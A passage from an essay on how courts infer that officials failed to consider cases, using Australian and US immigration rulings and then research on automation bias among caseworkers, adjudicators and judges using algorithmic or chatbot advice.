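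He did not necessarily have to read all 700 pages, because a minister may rely on accurate summaries. The department's two submissions and the two draft statements of reasons came to about 41 pages, which a quick reader could finish in the time. But the department had told him to consider all the material, so he at least had to work out which attachments he needed. The drafts he signed also stated repeatedly that he had "considered", "noted" or "accepted" various matters. The judges held that each of these words should describe something the minister had actually thought about, rather than serve as a formula, and that much thinking would have taken considerable time. They also took into account how much the men stood to lose, and that neither had a right to be heard first.

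The minister replied that he already knew the cases, having cancelled the same visas seven or eight months earlier. The court accepted that this was relevant, but he offered no evidence of what he remembered, and neither he nor his chief of staff gave evidence. Under the rule in *Jones v Dunkel* (1959), an Australian court may draw an inference more confidently if the one person who could contradict it stays silent without explanation. Other evidence must still support the inference, because the silence alone does not prove it.

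The men won, but the judges warned that a court should not lightly find that a minister failed to engage with a case. The claimant has the burden of proof, and such a finding "must be supported by clear evidence".

Few claimants will have evidence as good as this. The government produced some of it only because the court's chief justice had ordered an explanation of the delay in releasing the men. The evidence included a 7:49 pm text message in which one of the minister's staff predicted that he would have the decisions "sorted in 40 min". The estimate of reading time in *Mehrara*, by contrast, rested on disputed assumptions.

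Carrascalao lost on a narrower point, his argument that the minister had paid only lip service to a short set of representations from his solicitor. The court found that he had not proved it. Donnelly (2018), in *Failure to Give Proper, Genuine and Realistic Consideration to the Merits*, calls this illogical, because a court that finds no real consideration of a case cannot then say that the minister considered parts of it. The burden of proof answers some of that criticism. The minister could have read a few pages in the time, and the court did not have to find that he had read them, only that Carrascalao had not proved that the minister ignored them.

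Donnelly has a stronger point about another argument the men lost. The court accepted from the wording of the signed reasons that the minister had considered whether to act without giving the men notice, even though it had just declined to accept very similar wording as proof that he had considered everything else.

### When did the minister start reading?

In *Carrascalao* the judges knew roughly when the minister received the papers and when he signed. In the next case they knew both times exactly, but not when he started reading.

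Frederick Chetcuti, who was born in Malta, had lived in Australia since he was two. He served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. In March 2017, shortly before his sentence ended, the minister cancelled his visa but later agreed that a court should quash the cancellation. On 14 August, staff put the papers for a new decision on the minister's desk at 9:16 am. The minister's office learned at 10:14 that the court had quashed the cancellation, and the minister signed the new decision at 10:25.

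Chetcuti said the minister had started reading only after the 10:14 message, and so had spent at most 11 minutes on about 130 pages. The minister's lawyers accepted that 11 minutes would have been too short. The judge who first heard the case had needed more than 20 minutes to read 46 of the pages. But the lawyers said the minister could have started at 9:16, which would have given him up to an hour and nine minutes. The first judge thought this possible and ruled against Chetcuti, who had represented himself.

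Chetcuti won his appeal by two votes to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019). Justices Murphy and Rangiah thought it more likely than not that the minister had started after 10:14. They relied on three things:

- The department's papers asked him to consider the case after the court proceedings ended, and the 10:14 email said that he was "now able to consider the submission".
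- The form he signed stated that he had considered all the information provided "by, or on behalf of" Chetcuti. There was none, because nobody had told Chetcuti that a new decision was coming. The judges thought a minister who had read the papers properly would have noticed the mistake.
- The official who handled communications between the department and the minister's office could probably have said when he began, but the government did not call her as a witness.

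Justice O'Callaghan disagreed. The minister had agreed to the quashing order and knew it was coming, so it would have been natural for him to start reading while he waited. The sentence on the form was standard wording, and in O'Callaghan's view the minister's failure to delete it had no bearing on how long he had spent on the case.

I find the dissent persuasive about the form, since careful people sign standard forms without editing them. The missing witness matters more than the form, because only the minister's office knew when he sat down to read, and the majority quoted an eighteenth-century principle that courts should weigh evidence according to which side could have produced it. But under *Jones v Dunkel* the government's silence could only strengthen an inference that other evidence already supported, so the majority also needed the emails and the form.

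The majority also drew on *Burgess*, a 2018 case in which a judge found that a minister had spent no more than 15 minutes on a similar decision. Everyone advising that minister had intended him to wait for the court's order. In Chetcuti's case, however, according to one entry in the office's document system, the minister would consider the papers while awaiting notification. A reliable record of when he began could have settled the dispute either way.

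### Fifty appeals in a day

Evidence about an official's general workload is much weaker than a timeline for one case. Marwan Albathani, from Lebanon, sought asylum in the United States and said Hezbollah had beaten him. An immigration judge did not believe it had done so for political reasons. Albathani appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals. In April 2002, a single member upheld the result under a streamlined procedure that did not allow the member to give reasons.

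Albathani and the groups supporting him argued that a court could not tell whether board members were really reviewing cases. The member who rejected his appeal had decided more than 50 cases on one day that October, about one every ten minutes over nine hours. The figure came from the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, in which another immigrant's lawyer complained that there was "no way of knowing whether he read the file".

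The First Circuit judges in *Albathani v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2003) took the concern seriously. They had reviewed the record of Albathani's hearing themselves and stated in a correction to their opinion that nobody could do so in ten minutes. But they would not "infer from these numbers alone" that the board had skipped the review its regulations required. They pointed out that courts also dispose of some appeals in a single line because of heavy caseloads. They also thought the result was right, so a failure to review the case properly would have made no difference.

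The statistic had weaknesses that the court did not need to discuss. It described a day more than six months after the member had decided Albathani's appeal. It was also an average, and a member who spends two minutes on each of 30 simple appeals has almost eight hours left for the other 20.

The court said that evidence of "systemic violation" would have made it a different case. Later that year, an applicant named Haoud challenged the same procedure more successfully. He had told the board about an earlier decision that seemed to support him, and the board had rejected his appeal without giving reasons. The First Circuit considered whether the board had followed its own rules for using the procedure, and sent the case back. Haoud could point to something in his file that a careful reader should have dealt with, so he did not need to know how long anyone had spent on it.

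The benefits officer in the invented case had forty files to finish in a day. If he works seven hours, that is about ten minutes a file. This is almost the same rate as in *Albathani*, and the rate alone would probably persuade a court no more than it did there. The log showing that the cleaner's file was open for ninety seconds is closer to the evidence in *Carrascalao*, because it concerns her case specifically.

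### Fifteen months of unchanged drafts

Claimants have also argued that an official did not consider the case because he changed nothing in his staff's draft. In March 2016 the Australian minister cancelled the visa of Moses Folau, a New Zealander who had lived in Australia since he was five and had gone to prison for a violent assault. The minister signed the department's draft reasons without changing a word.

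Folau's lawyers then sent the minister a list of facts to admit, including that he had never asked for a change to the draft reasons in any other decision to refuse or cancel a visa on character grounds. Under the court's rules, the minister had 14 days to dispute these facts. His lawyers replied that he neither admitted nor disputed the one about his other decisions. That did not count as disputing it, so the court treated it as admitted for the purposes of the case. The admission covered every such decision from his appointment in December 2014 until he cancelled Folau's visa about 15 months later.

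Folau argued that the drafts were full of judgments on which reasonable people differ, such as how much risk the public should tolerate and how much weight to give a child's interests. Two people might reach the same result, but they would rarely weigh everything the same way. An official who agreed with every word of every draft for 15 months was probably asking only whether the reasons were defensible, not whether they were his own.

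A three-judge bench of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously rejected the challenge in *Folau v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). A minister may adopt reasons drafted by somebody else, as long as they are his actual reasons. This minister had received all the relevant material, chosen to decide the case personally, marked the option to cancel, and signed and dated the reasons. Justice Collier found no basis for inferring that he had not engaged with the case. She contrasted it with *Carrascalao*, where the minister had plainly not had enough time.

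Justices Murphy and Burley agreed with the result but were more troubled by the practice. They accepted that the admission was some evidence in Folau's favour, though not enough to outweigh the minister's signed statements. They called the practice a cause for concern, partly because an official who always adopts other people's reasons may be following an undisclosed policy or someone else's instructions.

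Their other reason was that there was no right of appeal if the minister decided personally. If he left the decision to a delegate, a person who lost could ask a tribunal to reconsider the merits. Parliament also required the minister to give reasons. The two judges doubted that it had meant to remove the right of appeal so that a minister could sign whatever the department had written. They said he could not "merely rubber stamp" the department's reasons and had to do more than review them.

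The admission was also less revealing than it seems, because it covered only decisions to cancel or refuse a visa, and the department drafted reasons in case the minister decided to cancel. It would still have been true if he had let half of the people stay, even though he would then plainly have been making choices. Folau needed to know how often the minister had rejected cancellation and how long he had usually taken. Murphy and Burley suggested that a future claimant might fill such gaps with a more detailed list of facts or with written questions.

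A benefits office that uses software to draft its letters could answer those questions from its records, by counting how often officers rejected a recommendation and how often they changed a reason instead of correcting a typing error. If the council knew that its officers had not changed any reasons in a year, it would be in much the same position as the minister, although *Folau* suggests that the council might still win.

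### A risk tool that stopped recommending release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, its officers often have discretion to release that person until the case is over. They must assess whether the person is dangerous or likely to abscond. From 2013, a risk-assessment tool helped them decide. It could recommend release without bond, release on bond, detention, or referral to a supervisor.

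According to the claimants in *Velesaca*, ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond in about 2015 and release in mid-2017. After that, it could recommend only detention, though it could still refer a case to a supervisor. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained the New York office's data through a freedom of information lawsuit, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. David Hausman, a doctoral student in political science, analysed the data for the court.

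| Outcome in New York | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released without bond | 16% | under 2% |
| All cases: bond set | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Low-risk cases: detained without bond | 53% (465 of 874) | 96% (310 of 322) |

The last row is the most persuasive because it covers only people whom the tool had rated as posing a low danger and a low risk of absconding. The office went from detaining about half of them to detaining nearly all. A fall in overall releases could mean that ICE had started arresting more dangerous people, but that would not readily explain the change in this group.

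ICE denied that it had a policy of refusing release, but Hellerstein (2020), in *Velesaca v. Decker*, found none of its explanations convincing. ICE pointed out that the tool was referring more cases to supervisors and that officers were departing from its recommendations more often, but neither fact explained why so many more people were in detention. ICE also said that 2,108 of the 2,477 people it arrested in the 2019 fiscal year had criminal convictions or pending charges. It did not show that this share had jumped in 2017, and the evidence suggested that arrests of people with no criminal background had risen. When a senior official swore that officers considered every case individually, the judge replied that ICE could not credibly dispute what "its own data strongly shows".

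He ordered the New York office not to apply stricter practices than it had used before June 2017. The ruling was preliminary, based on a finding that the claimants would probably succeed. The case later ended in a court-approved settlement, according to the Bronx Times' *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice*. In ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the claimants' lawyers alleged that ICE had kept using the changed 2017 version of the tool after the order.

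The statistics did not show that ICE had decided any particular case wrongly. Jose Velesaca had two convictions for drink-driving, and an immigration judge who considered his case separately also refused to release him. But he and the others were asking for individual assessments, so they had to prove only that the office had stopped making them. Hellerstein rejected their further claim that ICE ignored people's disabilities, because they had no data to support it.

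The judge cited several earlier cases in which courts had inferred a policy from a pattern of decisions. In *Damus v. Nielsen* (2018), two ICE offices had refused all asylum seekers' applications for release over eight months, although the agency had once granted more than 90 per cent. As in *Velesaca*, that judge could compare the refusals with an earlier period.

### When almost everyone is approved

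A one-sided pattern is harder to interpret without such a comparison. In 2014 the Obama administration announced DAPA, a programme to let more than four million parents of American citizens and permanent residents apply to stay temporarily and work. It did not put the programme through public rulemaking, which it said was unnecessary because officers would decide each application individually. Texas and 25 other states sued, arguing that the officers' discretion was not real.

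DAPA had not yet begun, so the states relied on DACA, the similar programme for people who had arrived as children. Officers had refused only about 5 per cent of DACA applications, and the states said those applicants had not met the fixed criteria. If officers never refused anyone who met the criteria, they were applying a rule.

An approval rate of 95 per cent is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because people choose whether to apply, and those who expect a refusal have good reason not to give their addresses to the department that could deport them. In *Texas v. United States* (2015), the majority of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, recognised this difficulty but still ruled for the states. *Texas v. U.S. Part III* (2015), by Blackman, who had filed a brief supporting the states, quotes the majority's finding that the DACA process "did not allow for discretion,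 regardless of the rates of approval and denial". The other evidence included detailed instructions to staff and a sworn statement from the president of the officers' union, who said managers made sure officers rubber-stamped applications that met the criteria.

Judge King dissented in *State of Texas v. USA*. She called the trial judge's finding that the promised discretion was a mere "pretext" clearly erroneous, and wrote that he had improperly shifted the burden of proof and had not even held a hearing to take evidence. Her objection about the hearing seems strong to me, because the government had sworn evidence that officers exercised judgment, and courts usually choose between conflicting witnesses by hearing them questioned. She was also right that the government's written instructions promised individual decisions for a programme that nobody had yet applied to.

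The US Supreme Court split evenly in 2016, which left the ruling in place (Fifth Circuit, 2025) but set no national precedent.

The burden of proof mattered greatly in all these cases. When deciding whether it could review DAPA at all, the majority in *Texas* counted against the government its failure to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it was deciding case by case. In *Carrascalao*, the judges required clear evidence from the claimants. The two courts could therefore reach opposite results from the same ambiguous approval rate.

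### Why not ask the official?

American courts rarely allow an official to be questioned under oath about whether he read a file, although that would be the simplest way to find out. Their reluctance comes from a long dispute about the fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents said that the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees without properly considering the evidence. In 1936 the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour on the principle that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the deciding official must consider the evidence, though others may sift it for him.

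The dispute returned to the Court several times. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the agents had questioned the secretary in court about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. The Court held that he should never have been questioned about this, reasoning that nobody may ask a judge how he reached a judgment and that officials deserve the same respect. This fits awkwardly with the earlier ruling that an official must consider the evidence, because a claimant usually cannot ask whether he did.

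Thirty years later, the Court described two exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), where the transport secretary had decided to fund a motorway through a Memphis park without giving formal findings. If an official made findings at the time, a claimant needs a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before questioning him. If he made none, questioning him may be the only way for a court to review the decision effectively.

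The first exception is hard to use, because a claimant needs evidence of bad faith before she can question the person most likely to supply it. The evidence often comes from documents instead. In the census citizenship question case, the Supreme Court accepted that the trial judge had ordered wider disclosure too early, but thought the documents it produced justified the order. The Court had earlier blocked questioning of the commerce secretary himself. In the humanities grants case, officials' depositions helped to show who had really made the decisions.

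The second exception could apply less often as language models spread. An agency that once issued refusals without findings can now attach a page of findings to each refusal, and under *Overton Park* those findings would help protect the official from questioning. A court could reasonably reply that the exception still applies unless the official made the findings himself, and that he has not done so if he did not read the draft.

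Australia has no equivalent of *Morgan*. Judges there may draw an adverse inference when a minister does not testify, but they do not do so readily because they accept that ministers are busy. In *Chetcuti*, the majority instead drew the inference from the government's failure to call an official. An American agency can usually stay silent about what its official was thinking without risking such an inference. Data like Hausman's is therefore more valuable to American claimants, who can use it without questioning officials about their thoughts. Computer logs should have the same advantage, because opening a document is not a mental process, though the agency may still argue that the logs are not part of the record.

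### How an agency could answer each kind of evidence

| Evidence | What it can prove | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on one file | The official could not have read and weighed what the law required | He had read the papers earlier, or an adequate summary was short |
| A heavy daily caseload | There is a risk that someone is skipping the work | Most cases were simple, or this one took longer |
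| Drafts signed unchanged | He never corrected the drafter's reasoning | He often rejected the proposed outcome, or discussed the case before anyone drafted reasons |
| A sudden change in outcomes | The office is following a new rule | The law or the mix of cases changed at the same time |
| A high approval rate | Very little alone | Weak applicants do not apply, or officers can identify refusals based on judgment |

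An agency can also make the evidence look better without improving its decisions. If a council warns its officers that auditors will look for files open for less than five minutes, some will leave files open without reading them. If it measures how many drafts they edit, they will make trivial changes, such as replacing "unable to" with "cannot". A claimant should therefore check whether any edits altered a finding or an outcome. Statistical tests across many files can help to show whether officers were careless or the cases were easy, but they will not show what happened in the claimant's own case.

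Several kinds of evidence that agree are harder to explain away than one. The judges in *Chetcuti* had an uncertain timeline, a mistake on a form and a missing witness, none of which would have been enough alone. In *Velesaca*, the software change made coincidence a much less likely explanation for the fall in releases.

Unlike the Australian claimants, the cleaner has a record from the council's system showing that the officer never opened the hospital letter, so she does not have to estimate how fast he reads.

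## How do officials behave when a system advises them?

The council's log shows that the benefits officer never opened the hospital letter, but not why. He may have been in a hurry, or he may have assumed that software which had processed the whole file would have mentioned anything important. The second would be an example of automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, quote a 1996 definition in which people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, they rely on a system's output instead of finding and weighing the information themselves. Researchers first noticed this in cockpit crews.

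It can lead to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system missed it. The officer made this error if he overlooked the cleaner's son because the summary left the son out. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as refusing a tenant who qualifies because the screen recommends refusal.

A 2012 review of 74 papers found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in many fields. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgment even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. Finding out which tendency prevails in a particular office requires evidence from that office.

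### A low score and a Moroccan name

The first experiments on automation bias in public administration took place in the Netherlands. Kazim and Tomlinson recount that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three studies between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in all. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a number predicting how well the teacher would perform. The researchers told one group that the number came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a human expert.

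Participants were not more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's in any of the three studies. In the third, whose participants were civil servants, they were less likely to follow it. The researchers attributed this to a scandal that had just been widely covered in the Dutch news, in which the tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality, among other things, to select childcare benefit claimants for scrutiny.

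The second study also varied the teachers' names. Some participants saw three traditionally Dutch names, while others saw a traditionally Moroccan name for the teacher with the lowest score. Participants were significantly more likely to act on the low score when the name was Moroccan. This is selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype they already hold. The effect appeared with both the human expert's scores and the algorithm's.

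The studies' main result was that they found no difference between deference to an algorithm and deference to a person, but they would have found the same if participants had followed both far too readily. The comparison tests whether computers have a special authority, which matters less to a court than to a psychologist, since the housing minister in *Lavender* acted unlawfully by deferring to a human colleague. The participants also had little experience of such tools, and an officer who has used a reliable one for a year may trust it more than they did.

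### Caseworkers who saw a chatbot's answer

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested advice in the style of a language model on 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the American food aid programme. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were based on mistakes that government offices commonly make. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53 to 100 per cent.

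The control group answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly. Caseworkers with a chatbot averaged 70 per cent, and even those with the worst chatbots beat the control group by 8 percentage points. But on the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers received wrong advice, that advice reduced accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points. The reduction was largest on the questions where people needed the least help.

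| Questions | Right answers with no advice | With wrong advice | With correct advice | Break-even accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 30% | 85% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 22% | 79% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 13% | 68% | 17% |

The last column follows from the other three. If *c* is a caseworker's accuracy alone, *w* her accuracy with wrong advice and *r* her accuracy with correct advice, a tool starts to help once the share of its advice that is correct exceeds

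$$p = \frac{c - w}{r - w}$$

Almost any chatbot improves caseworkers' answers to hard questions, but on easy questions a chatbot must be right about four times in five to avoid making their answers worse. That figure is rough because the study had only four easy questions. The formula also assumes that people follow good and bad chatbots equally often, which was roughly true in this study. An agency that buys a tool for difficult files and then uses it for every file could therefore make its routine decisions worse.

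The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it really was was only 0.04. They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions. They also rejected a lot of correct advice, and those whose chatbot was always right still got 35 per cent of the hard questions wrong. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so a supervisor could not have used response times to identify who was relying on them.

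These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, and nobody's benefits depended on their answers. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, and only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. On a check of whether they were reading the instructions closely, 37 per cent of participants failed. The researchers kept those people in the main results, reasoning that real caseworkers are distracted too, and found a similar pattern when they excluded them. Staff may also stop using a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of an assistive chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot with caseworkers in Los Angeles.

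Other recent experiments have found the same double effect. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), Indian community health workers judging clear-cut cases followed 85 per cent of a chatbot's correct answers and 59 per cent of its incorrect ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined people using a chatbot to search for information. Those who trusted the chatbot more did better when its first answer was right and worse when that answer was wrong.

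### A trial inside an unemployment agency

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that researchers ran with staff at Colorado's labour department. When someone leaves a job and claims unemployment benefit, the worker and the employer often give different accounts, and an official called an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The researchers built a tool, based on language models, that suggested topics to pursue and drafted the questions.

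Eight adjudicators used the tool on past claims in a secure copy of the agency's systems, so the trial did not affect any claimant. They worked with the tool one week and without it the next, with the order set by lottery. They produced 788 drafts, and six senior staff and quality reviewers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing which ones had been written with the tool.

The tool made almost no measurable difference. Adjudicators saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and reviewers did not prefer the assisted drafts. Adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the tool (4.3 versus 3.8). On complicated claims, editing took up the time they had saved. Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly.

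Reviewers preferred drafts by the model alone to the questions the agency had previously sent, by 54 per cent to 31. They also preferred what the adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to those earlier questions, by 56 per cent to 26. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or they may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew that someone was watching. An agency that had compared its new assisted drafts only with last year's questions would have credited the software with an improvement that its staff could make without it.

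Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics. Their drafts had been weaker than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. Two people are too few to base a policy on, but drafts of more equal quality would matter to claimants, who do not choose their adjudicator.

The trial provides little information about errors of commission. Follow-up questions have no single correct answer, so the researchers could not give an error rate for the tool, and they did not plant bad suggestions. All eight adjudicators thought it important to edit the drafts, which is some evidence against blind acceptance, but none of them was working under the pressure of a heavy daily caseload.

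### What a recommendation adds to a score

Experiments with invented or past cases don't show how officials act when a real person's liberty depends on their decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies such decisions through a change to Kentucky's bail system. After an arrest, a judge usually takes only minutes to decide whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. Judges could already find out whether a formula rated the defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money from anyone rated low or moderate.

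Judges received a new recommendation, but the formula that predicted risk did not change. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent. The share did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation.

The new policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some had ignored, so the recommendation may not explain all of the change. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the rest, the recommendation alone still increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Albright also found that lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could see without a formula that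 they were low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The evidence fits that account, but it would also fit judges who treated the recommendation as state policy. On either reading, a council that adds the word "refuse" to a risk score gives officers a reason to refuse that the score alone does not. A benefits officer who pays a tenant despite the warning takes the blame alone if the claim turns out to be fraudulent, and nobody is likely to blame him for a refusal that the software recommended.

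Removing a recommendation may also affect officials' decisions, as the fall in releases in *Velesaca* suggests. But Albright points out that ICE's risk predictions changed at the same time, so we cannot tell from that case how much each change contributed to the fall.

The Kentucky recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright found that lenient bail rose by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, although the two groups had fared about the same at these risk levels before the change. Most of the gap arose because judges who saw mainly white defendants responded more strongly to the recommendation, rather than because individual judges followed it for white defendants and overrode it for Black ones. When Albright compared defendants who came before the same judge, three-quarters of the gap disappeared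 and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

In an invented example, one judge sees 95 white defendants and 5 Black ones, and starts granting lenient bail 20 percentage points more often to both groups. Another sees 50 of each and starts granting it 5 points more often to both. Neither judge treats anyone differently by race, but across the two judges, the rate of lenient bail rises by about 15 points for white defendants and 6 for Black defendants. Kentucky's gap came mostly from this kind of uneven practice between courts, which nobody could detect by examining one judge's decisions. The Dutch experiment found a bias in how people read a score, which training or supervision might correct.

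### Do people improve on the advice they reject?

Laws and policies often assume that people who are free to overrule software will use that freedom to correct its mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this assumption on American bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022). They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

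This finding gives agencies only limited reason to discourage overrides. It depends on a measurable outcome, and a decision on hardship has no comparable one. A statute may also require officials to weigh factors that do not improve a prediction, such as the effect of a refusal on a child. An officer who departs from a score for that reason may predict less accurately and still decide as the law requires. One judge in ten also did at least as well as the algorithm when departing from it, so some people have useful knowledge that the algorithm lacks.

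Officials may also largely ignore a tool. The American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people went to jail or prison, and that judges varied widely in how closely they followed them. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns the type of bail judges set, not how many people were incarcerated. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that the first randomised field trial of a risk tool (sample size 1,891) found no effect on the main outcomes. It concludes that the available evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on such tools.

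That conclusion is reasonable for judges using risk scores, but it may not apply to a benefits office, where an officer decides alone and in private, using papers that the software has already summarised. The average effect can also be zero when some judges follow the tool too closely and others react against it.

### What makes people lean on advice

Workload is among the best-supported causes of automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson describe research in which the bias grew when several tasks competed for a person's attention. It also appeared when people had only one task, particularly if the system's output was hard to check. Under a heavy load, people may over-rely on a system they don't much trust. Too little work can also cause over-reliance, because people stop concentrating. Cutting the benefits officer's forty files to ten would probably help, but leaving him to watch a screen and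 approve whatever appears would not.

Difficulty of checking depends partly on design, so a summary with page references should invite less blind reliance than one without them.

People's trust in a system changes with experience, though not always sensibly. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, people first assumed that an automated aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. An officer who sees the software make one silly error might therefore ignore its next correct warning.

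People tend to examine a system's output more closely when a mistake would be serious, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that having to answer to others reduces automation bias. Kentucky's experience suggests that accountability can also increase this bias if superiors or the public ask for explanations only when an official departs from the recommendation.

### Warnings, explanations and deciding first

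The simplest remedy is to tell officials that the software makes mistakes. According to Gosciak and colleagues, earlier research offers limited evidence that such warnings work, and the warnings may also make people distrust correct advice. The EU's AI Act relies partly on making human overseers aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause that bias.

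Explanations can lead people to rely too much on a system. When Dzindolet's team told participants why a decision aid might err, they trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve this. An explanation that makes a mistake seem understandable does not help anyone spot the next one. Confidence scores may also raise trust without improving accuracy if the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

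Quoting the relevant rule word for word is more promising in principle, because an officer can look it up. Earlier work found that citations increased people's trust, and Gosciak's team is now testing whether they also make people more accurate. A busy officer may feel reassured by a citation without opening it.

How an agency presents the source of advice may matter more than one would expect. The Indian health workers accepted 90 per cent of the correct answers from a version called Health-Dept-Bot but only 9 per cent of the wrong ones. With another version, they accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. It is unclear why an official-sounding name would help people spot errors, and the study's estimates are imprecise, so another team should repeat it before any agency relies on it.

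Asking officials to record their own view before they see the advice would address the problem more directly, but none of the studies of professionals described here tested this. In Los Angeles the suggestion appeared beside the question, and in Colorado the suggested topics appeared on the same screen as the claim.

Their results give reason to expect that writing down an answer before seeing the advice would help in some cases and hurt in others. On easy questions, three-quarters of unaided answers were right, so a caseworker who had already written hers down might notice that the chatbot contradicted it. On hard questions, 78 per cent of unaided answers were wrong, and a caseworker who had written down a wrong answer might stick to it. An agency could test this by randomly assigning some officers to write a short note before seeing the recommendation and comparing their decisions with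 those of colleagues who see it at once.

### What a court could take from this

A claimant cannot prove that an official deferred to software just by showing that the software was available. Kazim and Tomlinson say that automation bias cannot be presumed, and the newer studies support them. Colorado's adjudicators rewrote their drafts, and the Los Angeles caseworkers rejected good advice as well as accepting bad advice. If the claimant has evidence of deference in her own case, the existing rules on relevance, fettering and inquiry could apply.

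The experiments count wrong answers, whereas the law requires the official to consider the question. A caseworker who accepts a correct suggestion without reading the client's details is marked correct in the experiment but would fail the test in *Tickner*. One who thinks hard about a plausible but mistaken suggestion and is persuaded by it makes an error of commission, even though she has considered the question. Laux and Ruschemeier also observe that proving automation bias often requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided, which may be impossible where the law leaves room for judgment.

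A judge can still use research to interpret facts about a particular office. The cleaner could point out that her officer had a heavy workload, a summary he could check only by reading the whole file, and a recommendation he could accept with one click. Those conditions make an officer more likely to defer to the system, so a judge could more readily infer from the unopened letter that he never considered her case.

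Testing the tool by itself does not show how good officers' decisions will be once they use it. In Los Angeles, caseworkers whose chatbots were right at least 96 per cent of the time averaged 76 per cent accuracy. If the *Tameside* duty to inquire extends to decision support, as Huq argues, a reasonable council would want to know how its own officers perform with the tool, including on the easy files they used to get right without it.

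Experienced caseworkers who had perfect advice on the screen still gave the wrong answer to about a third of the hard questions. This also weakens the council's argument against a remedy, that a careful officer would have followed a sound recommendation anyway. The council would need evidence of what its officers do when they read such a file, because good advice from the software does not show that they follow it.

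## What do statutes require of the human reviewer?

Legislation relies heavily on human reviewers, although research gives only mixed support for the idea that they will catch a system's mistakes. In Britain and the European Union (EU), data-protection law gives people strong rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them, and fewer when a human takes a meaningful part. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London local government, points out that human review has two legal roles. It helps determine whether the special rules on automated decisions apply, and data-protection law can also require it.

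### What an agency gains by adding a reviewer

Suppose the council receives 10,000 applications for hardship payments a year and refuses 4,000. If software decides alone, the council must let the people it refuses ask for a human review. If a fifth of them do, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 400 hours. If officers instead spend ninety seconds approving each of the 10,000 recommendations, the work takes 250 hours, and the council can argue that nobody has a right to a further review. The figures are invented, but they show how a nominal reviewer could save an agency time while leaving applicants with fewer rights.

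Something similar seems to have happened in recruitment. The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Yet Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many had described their tools as decision support. They may have misunderstood the law rather than tried to avoid it, but applicants could miss out on the safeguards either way.

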